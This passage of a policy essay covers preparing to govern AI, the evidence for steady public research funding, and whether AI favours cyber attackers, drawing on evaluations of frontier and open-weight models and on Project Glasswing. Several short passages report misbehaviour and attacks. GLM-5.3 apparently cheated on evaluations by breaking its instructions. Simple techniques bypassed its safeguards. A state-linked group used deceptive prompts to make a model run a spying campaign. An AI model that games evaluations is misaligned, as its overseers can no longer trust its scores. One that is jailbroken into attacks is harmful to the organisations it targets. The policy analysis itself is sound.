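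In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock offer the fullest defence of preparing first. They assume that transformative AI may well arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. They expect it to need some regulation eventually, because it will have military as well as civilian uses. Their argument depends most on the assumption that institutions capable of governing it take a long time to build. They reject reliance on the market, because competition rewards speed and companies do not bear all the harm from the gravest risks. They also reject strict precaution, because it could drive development abroad and gives little guidance on what to regulate.

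Their alternative, which they call radical optionality, is to avoid heavy regulation now while building the ability to regulate quickly. They want governments to collect information from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, share findings with allies, build the capacity to test models before release, and write legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. Companies would also get voluntary standards for protecting their models from theft. These measures shorten both the time needed to decide and the lead time in the timing condition. Winter and Bullock say the burden on companies would be negligible and taxpayers would bear the cost.

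That is plausible for voluntary standards and protected reporting, but less certain for the mandatory testing they also propose, which could delay every major release. They also suggest that virtually anything a government can do to improve the odds even slightly will be worth its cost. The worked example does not support this. In that example, preparing saves 80 compared with waiting if the danger is real, but it is the cheapest choice only if it costs less than 8, and then only at some probabilities. If it costs more, the government should either act now or wait. Flexible powers also make it easier for officials to impose bad rules quickly.

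## Why keep innovation funding steady, and should it be?

Sarma and colleagues argue for keeping innovation funding steady because the benefits compound, projects take years, and stopping and starting is costly. They offer no data for these reasons, but studies of other fields, mainly medicine, provide some. The evidence is strongest for the claim that stopping and starting is costly.

### What the money buys

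Public AI funding pays for university research grants, computing time for researchers who could not otherwise afford it, specialist training, shared infrastructure such as datasets and data centres, and the technical staff who evaluate AI for governments. The White House requested $2.8 billion for AI research and development in fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research outside medicine, says it spends roughly $650 million a year on AI. By comparison, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are together investing hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026, much of it in data centres for AI. The federal request is less than 1 percent of that total.

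The bodies that test AI for governments cost even less. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examines commercial models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. In a June budget update, NIST (2026) put CAISI's budget at $11.0 million and the request for fiscal 2027 at $28.0 million. The same request would cut NIST as a whole by 28 percent, from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects that members of Congress had added. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal to the committees that write the budget, gives CAISI's 2026 allocation as $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research. For comparison, Sarma and colleagues estimate that training one leading model costs between $100 million and $1 billion.

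Britain has spent more on testing, but its funding for computing has been erratic. It gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. The university had already spent about £30 million on a building for it. Ten months later the same government revived the supercomputer with up to £750 million and promised £2 billion for its wider AI plan.

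The European Commission puts about €1 billion a year into AI through its research and digital programmes, and its AI Office is responsible for evaluating the most capable models. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres. Most of the €200 billion would come from private investors. Europe starts from a weak position. *AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing at 5 percent.

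### What public research returns, and when

The best estimates of the return on public research come from *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023). Fieldhouse and Mertens reviewed every major change in the research budgets of five American agencies since the Second World War and isolated those that were largely unexpected and had no obvious connection with other causes of growth. In data from 1948 to 2021, private businesses became more productive after an increase in nondefense research funding, but the effect became clear only after eight to 15 years.

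Fieldhouse and Mertens' estimates imply that nondefense research spending has a yearly return of roughly 150 percent, with a full range of 140 to 210 percent. Nondefense research capital, the accumulated stock of past research spending after depreciation, has averaged 3.9 percent of GDP, so adding 1 percent to that stock costs about 0.039 percent of GDP. They estimate that this raises output by about 0.06 percent for as long as the stock is maintained. They detected no lasting gain from defense research within 15 years, perhaps because secrecy limits its spread or because the gains take longer to appear.

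These estimates are averages over a portfolio in which NASA and medical research account for most of the additional money, so they may not apply to AI. They are also stronger evidence for a larger budget than for a steadier one, since a high return is a reason to spend more in any year. On compounding, Fieldhouse and Mertens found that higher budgets led to more doctorates in science and engineering, more working researchers and more patents, all of which can contribute to later research. They did not test whether a steady budget yields more than an equally large one that rises and falls.

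The long delay does support steady funding, because a government that renews programmes only after proof of success will cancel most of the good ones. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2026) estimates that fully funding the research increases authorised in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act would raise American productivity by 0.2 to 0.4 percent, but only after seven years or more.

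Some projects produce results quickly. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of federal research grants, examined when older grants led to publications. About 35 percent of NSF grants produced at least half of their lifetime publications within the first year. For grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, the share was 25 percent within one year and about a third within two. Early output also predicted later output. A funder can therefore learn something about a project long before it affects the economy, although publications are a much weaker measure of value than productivity.

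### A budget that doubled and then stalled

Between 1998 and 2003 the US government doubled the NIH budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) report in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that budget growth then fell to 3 percent in 2004 and to zero by 2007, when inflation had left the budget 6.6 percent below its 2004 value. Laboratories had expanded, so more scientists competed for less money.

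| NIH research grants | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| New awards | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate, new applications | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Success rate, first submission | 18.7% | 17.0% | 7.9% |
| Success rate, renewals | 47.6% | 49.4% | 35.0% |

By 2006 NIH had about twice its pre-doubling budget, but it made only 4 percent more new awards than in 1997, and applicants were less likely to win one. This was partly because the average new award had grown from $217,000 to $360,000. Rejected applicants reapplied, which increased the number of applications, burdened reviewers and delayed some projects by perhaps a year.

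According to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding*, the NIH budget lost 22 percent of its purchasing power between 2003 and 2015. The number of scientists who applied for grants over a five-year period rose from about 60,000 to nearly 90,000, while the number who won one stayed at about 27,500.

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the damage with a model that economists use for investment in factories:

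K(t) = I(t) + (1 − δ) × K(t − 1).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 1,000 scientists and 5 percent leave each year. It needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To double in five years, it must take in 250 newcomers in the first year and 290 in the fifth. It then needs only 100 a year to stay at 2,000 scientists, so openings fall by almost two-thirds even though nobody has cut the budget. If the field doubles over 20 years instead, the number of newcomers peaks at about 148 a year before settling at 100.

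Rapid growth also disrupts laboratories and forces them to hire in a rush. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that this disruption rises faster than the rate of growth, so that opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. On that assumption, gradual growth is the least disruptive way to build a larger research system, and they suggest that governments choose a target for research spending as a share of GDP and approach it smoothly. A steady policy can therefore include a rising budget. But their model has no deadline, and faster growth may be worth the additional disruption if a government needs safety research within three years.

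It is hard to show that the doubling produced much additional science. Freeman and Van Reenen report that American biomedical publications kept growing at about the same rate, though nobody knows what would have happened without the money. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compares surveys of biomedical postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after their doctorates) from before and during the increase. Postdocs stayed longer in these posts but on average published no more, although permanent residents from abroad did publish more. The last survey was in 2003, too early to capture slower benefits. Sampat (2023) reviews the record in *Doubling Down*, calls the effects mixed, and advises governments to combine any future increase with experiments and evaluation.

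### Gaps between grants

Even a short gap in funding is disruptive. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) used payment records from 31 American universities to follow laboratories whose main NIH grant was up for renewal. All of them eventually won renewal, and the study compared those that waited more than 30 days for the new money with those that did not.

Among laboratories with a single major grant, those with a funding gap spent 52 percent less over 16 months, starting three months before the old grant expired, and 96 percent less in the worst month. Their spending took about nine months after the expiry date to catch up, and most of the reduction was in payments to staff. Laboratories with several major grants kept their spending stable because they could draw on their other grants.

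NIH did not choose at random which laboratories had to wait, and it may have renewed the better ones first. This selection is unlikely to explain such an abrupt fall in spending. It matters more for publications, where Tham's estimates are too imprecise to show whether the gaps did any harm. The records also don't show how many people the laboratories lost permanently, since some may have moved to teaching posts or been paid from other university funds.

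The result for laboratories with several grants suggests an inexpensive remedy. A government that cannot guarantee its total budget can still protect projects by overlapping their grants or by providing *bridge funding*, temporary money that lasts until a grant is renewed. AI laboratories may need this protection even more than medical ones, because AI specialists can usually find well-paid work in industry at short notice and many would probably not come back.

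### AI's own funding collapses

AI research has twice lost much of its public support. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and Britain then ended support for AI research at all but a few universities. In the United States, after Congress began to insist that military research serve a direct military purpose, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, cut back its open-ended AI projects, including work on speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University.

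AI funding recovered in the 1980s, after Japan announced a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers. Britain responded with the £350 million Alvey programme and the United States with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion over a decade. Much of the enthusiasm was for expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by specialists. These were expensive to maintain and failed in unfamiliar situations. From 1987 new managers at DARPA cut AI funding sharply, and the market for the specialised computers that ran expert systems collapsed.

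Both collapses support part of Sarma and colleagues' argument, since inflated forecasts attracted money that was withdrawn when results disappointed. But the funders also had evidence that particular methods did not work, and continuing to pay for those methods would have been wasteful. Their mistake was to abandon much of the field along with the methods. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, were out of favour for years at a time. From 2004 the Canadian research institute CIFAR gave modest long-term support to Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who went on to make neural networks work. This is a single success, which also depended on faster computers, and nobody keeps a list of unfashionable ideas that were rightly abandoned. But it illustrates the value of maintaining several lines of research at low cost while cutting those that fail.

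### Interruptions in 2025 and 2026

For fiscal 2026, the White House asked for research cuts of 41 percent at NIH and 55 percent at NSF, by the Congressional Research Service's calculation. Congress rejected the cuts and gave all five main research agencies more than the president requested, according to the Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, from the engineers' society ASME, reports that Congress provided $8.75 billion for the whole of NSF after the White House requested $3.9 billion. The White House then asked for about $4.0 billion for 2027.

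Steady budget totals did not keep money flowing to researchers. In early 2025 NIH unexpectedly ended 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers’ demographic groups*). In 2026 the money Congress had provided arrived late. Halfway through the fiscal year, NIH had spent only 15 percent of its $38 billion for grants and contracts, according to *What is “Slow Spending?”* by AAU, an association of research universities. By mid-March NSF had made about 70 percent fewer new grants than usual, and NIH had published 14 calls for proposals since January. At the 2024 rate of 756 a year, NIH would have published about 150 by then. AAU's member universities depend on this money, but the gaps are too large for selective counting to explain.

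Some of the losses may be permanent. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) describes an empty Harvard laboratory whose 60-year-old head, Eddy, thinks the loss of funding set his work back by a decade. In *Before the Exodus?* (2026), Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed young American scientists and found that barely half expected to stay in academic research, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. The share who expected to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. People often don't act on such intentions, but so large a fall in six months is alarming for a country that relies on a supply of specialists. Researchers and companies told the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, that the uncertainty makes it impossible to commit to long projects.

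A steady total can also hide large changes in what the money pays for. NIH gave medical physicists about as much in fiscal 2025 as in 2024, but *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* (2026) found that the composition of that funding had changed dramatically and that awards won in open competition had fallen. Such a change harms new researchers most, because most of them rely on a first grant to set up a laboratory.

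AI has so far gained from these shifts. Scientific American (2026) reported a White House plan to spend $5 billion on AI for science, with money from NSF, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding falls in 2027. Buntz (2026), in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, found $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers in a 2027 request that would cut nondefense research by 10 percent. A government can thus keep increasing its AI budget and still damage AI research, because the field draws researchers from mathematics, statistics and other fields that depend on the rest of the budget.

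### Is public money too small to matter?

Public funding is nearly irrelevant to training ever larger models because private companies spend so much more. The whole federal request for AI research would pay for between three and 28 training runs at Sarma and colleagues' prices and leave nothing for anything else.

Governments have reason to fund research even when industry spends more. Freeman and Van Reenen give the standard argument that companies invest less in research than would be best for society, because others learn from their discoveries and they capture only part of the benefit. This is most true of basic research. They add that the argument has become weaker for any single country, since knowledge crosses borders quickly and foreigners share the benefits. In AI, the argument applies especially to work that companies have little reason to do or publish, such as independent tests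 of their own products. The National Science and Technology Council also describes federal AI research as a complement to industry's investments. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that public research in general attracts some additional private research, though the increase after a rise in nondefense funding is small.

Small budgets can also pay for a lot of expertise. If one specialist costs $500,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the $17 million increase requested for CAISI would pay for 34 more. CFG ranks hiring AI experts at near-industry pay among its most urgent recommendations, because a government needs them to carry out almost everything else. But these experts are hard to find. Freeman and Van Reenen note that when scientists are scarce, a sudden increase in funding raises their pay before it produces more research. This is another reason to train specialists continuously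 rather than wait for an emergency.

### Does steady funding bring the danger sooner?

If public funding speeds up AI, it also shortens the time left to prepare for dangerous capabilities. Public budgets are too small to add much to industry's computing power, but that only partly answers the objection, because a cheap discovery at a university can make everyone's computing more productive.

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*, the principle that governments should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. The reason is that the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as whether they arrive, as with a vaccine, which is worth much more before an epidemic than after it.

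An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to funding. Suppose that a dangerous capability will be widely available in 36 months and the defence against it will take 40. General AI funding brings the capability forward by three months, and defence funding brings the defence forward by eight. With neither programme, the defence is four months late, and with general funding alone it is seven months late. With both, it is ready one month before the capability spreads. A mixed programme therefore improves safety if it speeds up the defence more than the dangerous capability. Defence funding alone would leave four months to spare, but the country would give up the other benefits of general research.

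The two kinds of research are hard to separate in practice. Researchers developed training on human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, but it also helped turn language models into popular commercial products. A programme to find software flaws automatically can help attackers as well as defenders. Work on evaluating models, protecting them from theft and hardening important software is easier to justify because it contributes less to general capability. American budget plans do not consistently favour such work. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) reports that the 2027 request would cut the main civilian cyberdefence agency's funding by about $707 million while increasing funding for AI research.

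People who want AI development to slow down object to public money for more capable systems, but usually not to public research itself. The 2023 open letter proposing a pause also called for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". An October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Even such a ban would need publicly funded experts to judge whether the conditions had been met and check that companies complied.

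A government can also attach conditions to its support. It could require a company that uses public computing to let officials test its models before release and to protect the models from theft. The US government has set limits of this kind in biology. From October 2014 to December 2017 it withheld new funding from certain experiments that might make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, while it continued to pay for most other research on viruses. It then resumed funding under a special review process. Such conditions can keep a government from funding the dangers it is trying to prevent, but they cannot replace regulation because they have little effect on a company that can do without the money.

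Funding can stay steady under such conditions if researchers know them in advance. A laboratory can plan around a published rule that excludes certain experiments or requires a security review, but not around an unexpected termination like those of 2025. The problems that Freeman and Van Reenen, and Tham, describe come from unpredictable money and abrupt change, and a stable rule about how the money may be spent causes much less of either. Sarma and colleagues' argument therefore does not support unconditional funding, though the phrase "continuously regardless of timeline beliefs" could be read that way.

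### How to change the mix without stopping

Sarma and colleagues' argument supports keeping total funding steady when forecasts change, but it only weakly supports a fixed mix of projects. Protecting work already under way is sensible, but they warn that "static investments, however sound, will not be sufficient" if progress speeds up.

Shorter timelines should change what innovation funding supports. If powerful AI is 20 years away, basic research and doctoral training are excellent investments. If it may arrive within four years, most of the gains that Fieldhouse and Mertens measured would come too late, and a doctoral student who starts now may graduate after the decisive choices have been made. Funding experienced evaluators, computing time on existing machines and the protection of important software would produce results sooner. CFG reaches a similar conclusion from five scenarios for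 AI's future, ranging from a plateau to AI systems that automate their own improvement. In the fastest scenario, governments must already have what they need because they cannot build it quickly enough. CFG's recommendations rest on the judgement of its own evaluators. The options it lists as holding up in all five scenarios include both quick measures, such as hiring, and slow ones, such as the science of AI safety.

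Moving all funding into quick projects would be a bet that powerful AI will arrive soon. If it didn't, the country would have fewer specialists and fewer new ideas in the 2030s. A funder who is unsure should support both quick and long projects and adjust the proportions as forecasts and evidence change, mostly through new awards. If grants last four years and expire evenly, a quarter of the money becomes available each year, so an agency can redirect half its portfolio within two years without ending any project early. This is too slow for anyone who expects powerful AI sooner than that. The government would then have to either add money for the urgent work and accept some waste from rapid growth, or end existing projects early and use bridge funding to keep their teams together.

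## What evidence would show that AI favours cyber attackers over defenders?

Unlike innovation funding, security measures are supposed to wait for evidence. In cybersecurity, a model's test score is not enough to show that the balance between attackers and defenders has shifted, because both can use the same skill. If a model can find flaws in software, an attacker can use it to break in, and the software's maker can use it to repair those flaws first.

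A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's owner never allowed, such as reading files or taking control of a computer. An *exploit* is working code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a *patch* is the maker's repair. A flaw can exist for years before anyone notices it. It can do harm if attackers find it and write an exploit before the maker finds it, writes a patch and gets users to install it. AI may speed up each step by a different amount. AI favours attackers if more attacks succeed than would have without it.

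### Modelling the race as a queue

Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, treat the race as a queue. An organisation's *attack surface* is the number of flaws still open, N. From one period to the next it changes by

N(t + 1) = N(t) + V(t) − P(t) − E(t),

where V is the number of new flaws, P the number that defenders patch and E the number that attackers exploit. N cannot fall below zero. A flaw leaves the queue as soon as either side gets to it.

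In the numerical example, defenders have a fixed capacity for patching, while attackers exploit flaws at a rate proportional to N, the number of open flaws, because more open flaws give them more targets. AI speeds things up by a factor of four. The last column of the table is a check. When the queue is steady, as many flaws must leave as enter, so exploits should equal new flaws minus patches.

| Rates per unit of time | New flaws | Patching capacity | Exploits, as published | Exploits, by the check |
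|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 2.5 |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 10 |
| AI for attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 17.5 |

The published figures are lower than the check implies, but both columns show the same pattern. When only attackers have AI, exploits rise six- or sevenfold, even though AI speeds up attackers only fourfold, and when both sides have it, exploits rise exactly fourfold. Yun and colleagues conclude that defenders who only match the attackers' acceleration may still be attacked more often.

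That conclusion depends on where the new flaws come from. With AI on both sides, attackers still reach about 41 percent of flaws first, by the published figures. They exploit four times as many per month only because four times as many appear. If AI mostly uncovers old flaws sooner, the supply runs down. Out of 1,000 hidden flaws, attackers would exploit about 410 with or without AI, but in a quarter of the time with it. The higher rate would last only if people also created flaws faster. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, think this is happening because people with little coding expertise use AI to write software that companies then adopt.

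Real patching is also less regular than the example. Yun and colleagues fitted a more general version of their model to 4,410 flaws recorded in 260 open-source projects between 2016 and 2024. Very long patching delays were common enough that a burst of new flaws affected the backlog long afterwards. An average patching time hides these delays, which give attackers their best opportunities. In simulations on the same data, defenders who adjusted their effort as the backlog changed had over 90 percent fewer open flaws on average, at no additional cost. An organisation can therefore greatly reduce its backlog without better AI.

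Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, add that a flaw which some attackers are already using attracts others. Let g be the rate at which the group attacking a flaw grows, d the rate at which defenders discover flaws, and s their spare patching capacity, meaning the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws appear. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if

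g < d and g < s.

In their example, each attacker draws in others at a rate of 0.4 and leaves at a rate of 0.25, so g is 0.15. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and can patch 1.0 per unit of time while 0.8 new ones appear, so s is 0.20. Both conditions hold, and attackers exploit a flaw 34 times on average before defenders patch it.

Now suppose that AI doubles the capabilities of both sides. Attackers draw in others at a rate of 0.8 but leave at the same rate as before, so g rises to 0.55, almost four times its old value. Spare patching capacity rises to 1.2, which is ample, but discovery rises only to 0.50, so defenders no longer find flaws fast enough and the expected number of exploits has no upper limit. Defenders would have to become more than 2.2 times as capable to prevent this.

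An infinite average is an artefact of a model in which attackers never run out of targets, and it arises from rare flaws that stay hidden for a very long time. The outcome also depends on which rates the researchers assume AI multiplies, and neither group measured those rates for any actual AI system. The two models do show that equal improvement on both sides can shift the balance, and that discovery, patching and exploitation need to be measured separately.

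### What each measure can show

Researchers have seven main kinds of evidence, each of which covers part of the race.

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Whether a model can find or exploit flaws in prepared software | Who will use the skill, and against what defences |
| Simulated attacks | Whether a model can combine many steps without help | Whether it would succeed with someone watching |
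| Time to exploit | How long users have before a known flaw becomes dangerous | How many attackers will bother, and whom they will attack |
| Time to patch | How fast makers repair flaws and users install the repairs | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| Counts of exploited flaws | Whether attackers use more flaws than before | The number of victims per flaw, and attacks that nobody detected |
| Incident reports | What attackers have actually done with AI | How common such attacks are |
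| Lag of open-weight models | How soon anyone can run a capability without safeguards | Whether attackers will take it up |

The most direct evidence would be that organisations suffer more successful attacks than they would have without AI. Nobody can observe how many they would have suffered, so the best substitute is to compare organisations that have a new AI system with similar ones that don't. This comparison is rarely possible because most systems go on sale to everyone at once.

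### Tests and simulated attacks

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it before release. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden item. Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise at that level.

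AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, from first exploration to full control. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Progress continued after the release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview took over the same network in six of ten attempts. In three of ten, it took over a different simulated network that no earlier model had taken over. A government that tests a model only once, before release, can therefore have an outdated result within weeks.

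AISI estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend. The estimate is rough for the longest tasks, because only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits the computing a model may use per task so that results are comparable over time, which understates what the best models can do.

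These tests are good evidence of capability but much weaker evidence of the balance between attackers and defenders, because the simulated networks have no defenders. Nobody watches for intruders, and a model is not penalised for setting off an alarm. The tests also begin after the attacker has gained access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but AISI cannot tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Detection could matter a great deal, since Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

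A score can also overstate what a model can do. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, broke its instructions in some evaluations by the security company Irregular. The model also succeeded at attacks with several stages, so the cheating does not make it harmless, but testers have to check how a model reached its answers.

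Defenders can run similar experiments on their own systems. Over two weeks, AISI used several leading models to search a test copy of its research platform for mistakes. It found and fixed several, including a cloud set-up error that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. This result comes from only one organisation, with unusually skilled staff, but human experts had missed the error.

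### How long do defenders have the better model?

How far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, which stay on their developers' servers, is a practical estimate of the adaptation buffer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly describes this lag as preparation time for defenders.

It estimated that the lag was four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on short exercises and a model from the previous November on simulated networks. The US government's CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities as level with those of Opus 4.6.

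*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), which the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026, combines cyber tests into one index. On that index, the newer GLM-5.3 scored about where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. That lag is longer than the four-month average for general ability since January 2026, which Epoch AI reports in *Open-weight models*. A developer may therefore be further behind in hacking than in general ability.

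The estimates leave it unclear whether open-weight models have reached the level of Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argued in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published in September, that comparable models had arrived five months after Mythos Preview was announced. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in emphasising the dangers of unrestricted rivals. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so Lee and Barry's lag would put it level with the leading models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both may be right if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but less reliably, which would still be enough for many attacks.

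Results for another Chinese model, Kimi K3, show how much the choice of test matters. AISI and CAISI jointly examined it in July 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the findings. Kimi K3 took over the 32-step network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. In a separate test of 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never achieved the most severe result, full control over what the target program does, while the best closed models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 was far behind on both tests, but the first showed that it can sometimes take over a weakly defended network by itself.

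The remaining capability gap between open-weight and closed models matters less because open-weight models have weaker safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The same techniques all failed against Anthropic's protected models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a finding by the non-profit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it received. Open-weight models also cost less to use, so an attacker can afford one that usually fails. One attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

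The buffer can be longer than the lag because criminals need time to adopt a new model, or shorter because some attackers don't wait for an open-weight one. In 2025, for example, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used deceptive prompts to get one of the company's models to run a spying campaign against about 30 organisations.

### Project Glasswing

To give defenders a head start, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale and, through Project Glasswing, let 12 launch partners use it to search their own and open-source software for flaws. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to organisations that secure open-source software. By Anthropic's count, the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within the first month. IBM joined in May, and about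 150 more organisations received access on 2 June.

A count of discoveries shows that the model worked, but doesn't show whether anyone became safer. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London, looks for that effect in the records of about 177,000 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. It compares the programme's 12 launch partners and IBM with two groups of firms that lacked access. One group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. The other is 26 large firms from elsewhere. Some of these may have joined the programme in June, so that comparison ends in May.

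The method compares changes, not levels. It allows each firm its own usual number of flaws and each month its own general rise or fall, and attributes the remaining difference after April 2026 to access:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access.

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products made public each month. Compared with the Chinese firms, β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures rose by about 120 percent, adding 36 flaws per firm each month to an average of 29. High-impact flaws rose more, to two and a half times their previous number, so the firms were not inflating their counts with trivial bugs. Flaws found by a firm's own staff rose from four a month to 32.

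| Effect of access on flaws in the firms' products | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number disclosed | +120% | +40% (until May) |
| Share exploited within one month | −0.92 points, from 1.42% | −0.61 points, from 1.64% (may be chance) |
| Share exploited within three months | −0.78 points, from 1.73% (may be chance) | −1.24 points, from 1.89% |
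| Share already exploited when disclosed | −0.85 points, from 1.20% | −0.87 points, from 1.42% |
| Share with public exploit code within three months | −0.71 points, from 3.64% (may be chance) | +0.95 points, from 3.15% (may be chance) |

The two estimates for disclosures differ widely, mostly because they cover different periods. In the first two months of access, disclosures also rose modestly relative to the Chinese firms, by about 27 and 68 percent. The rise became large only in summer, after the other comparison had ended. The larger estimate therefore depends on whether the Chinese firms are a fair guide to what the others would have disclosed without access. The Chinese firms are much smaller and must report flaws to their government within two days. However, Mosk found no sign that Chinese disclosure practice changed in 2026, and a test with an imaginary launch date one year earlier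 showed no effect, which makes the comparison reasonably convincing.

The fall in the share of exploited flaws is weak evidence that defenders gained, because it came mostly from these firms disclosing more flaws. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's disclosed flaws within three months, both before and after the launch. Monthly disclosures rose from 350 to 580, so the exploited share fell from 1.9 to 1.1 percent. Mosk acknowledges this and treats the lower share as suggestive. The number of exploited flaws did not measurably change, and the data rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall.

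Even so, the result answers an old worry that disclosing flaws leads to more attacks, since it informs attackers as well as users. Disclosures doubled without leading to many more attacks. Exploit code that anyone can download increased by about two thirds against the large non-Chinese firms, roughly in step with disclosures, but attackers did not use more flaws. Mosk's explanation is that they have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding targets. If so, the reassuring result depends on a shortage of skilled attackers, which AI may end.

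Giving some firms access also affected others. Independent researchers who earn rewards for finding flaws reported 57 percent fewer flaws in Glasswing firms' software if they had previously worked only on that software, and about two and a half times as many in the products of other non-Chinese firms. The programme may therefore have made some excluded firms' software safer too.

Patching kept up with the flaws that became public. Mosk used data from a programme that reports flaws to software makers and records when the patch is ready, and found that the Glasswing firms did not patch more slowly. His estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent, but they cover only flaws that had already been repaired. The 13 firms disclosed about 470 additional flaws a month, while Glasswing's partners had found over 10,000 serious ones in the first month. At that pace, publishing them all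 would take about 21 months. This is only a rough indication, because many of the 10,000 were probably in other organisations' software, but it suggests that repair, not discovery, is now the bottleneck.

Mosk's study can't settle whether AI favours attackers. Attackers did not have Mythos Preview, and nearly all the exploitation he counted happened before GLM-5.3 had been available for long, so he measured what happens when only defenders have the better model. This is the reverse of Yun and colleagues' worst case. Mosk also observed when makers released patches, but not when users installed them.

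### The case that attackers gain more

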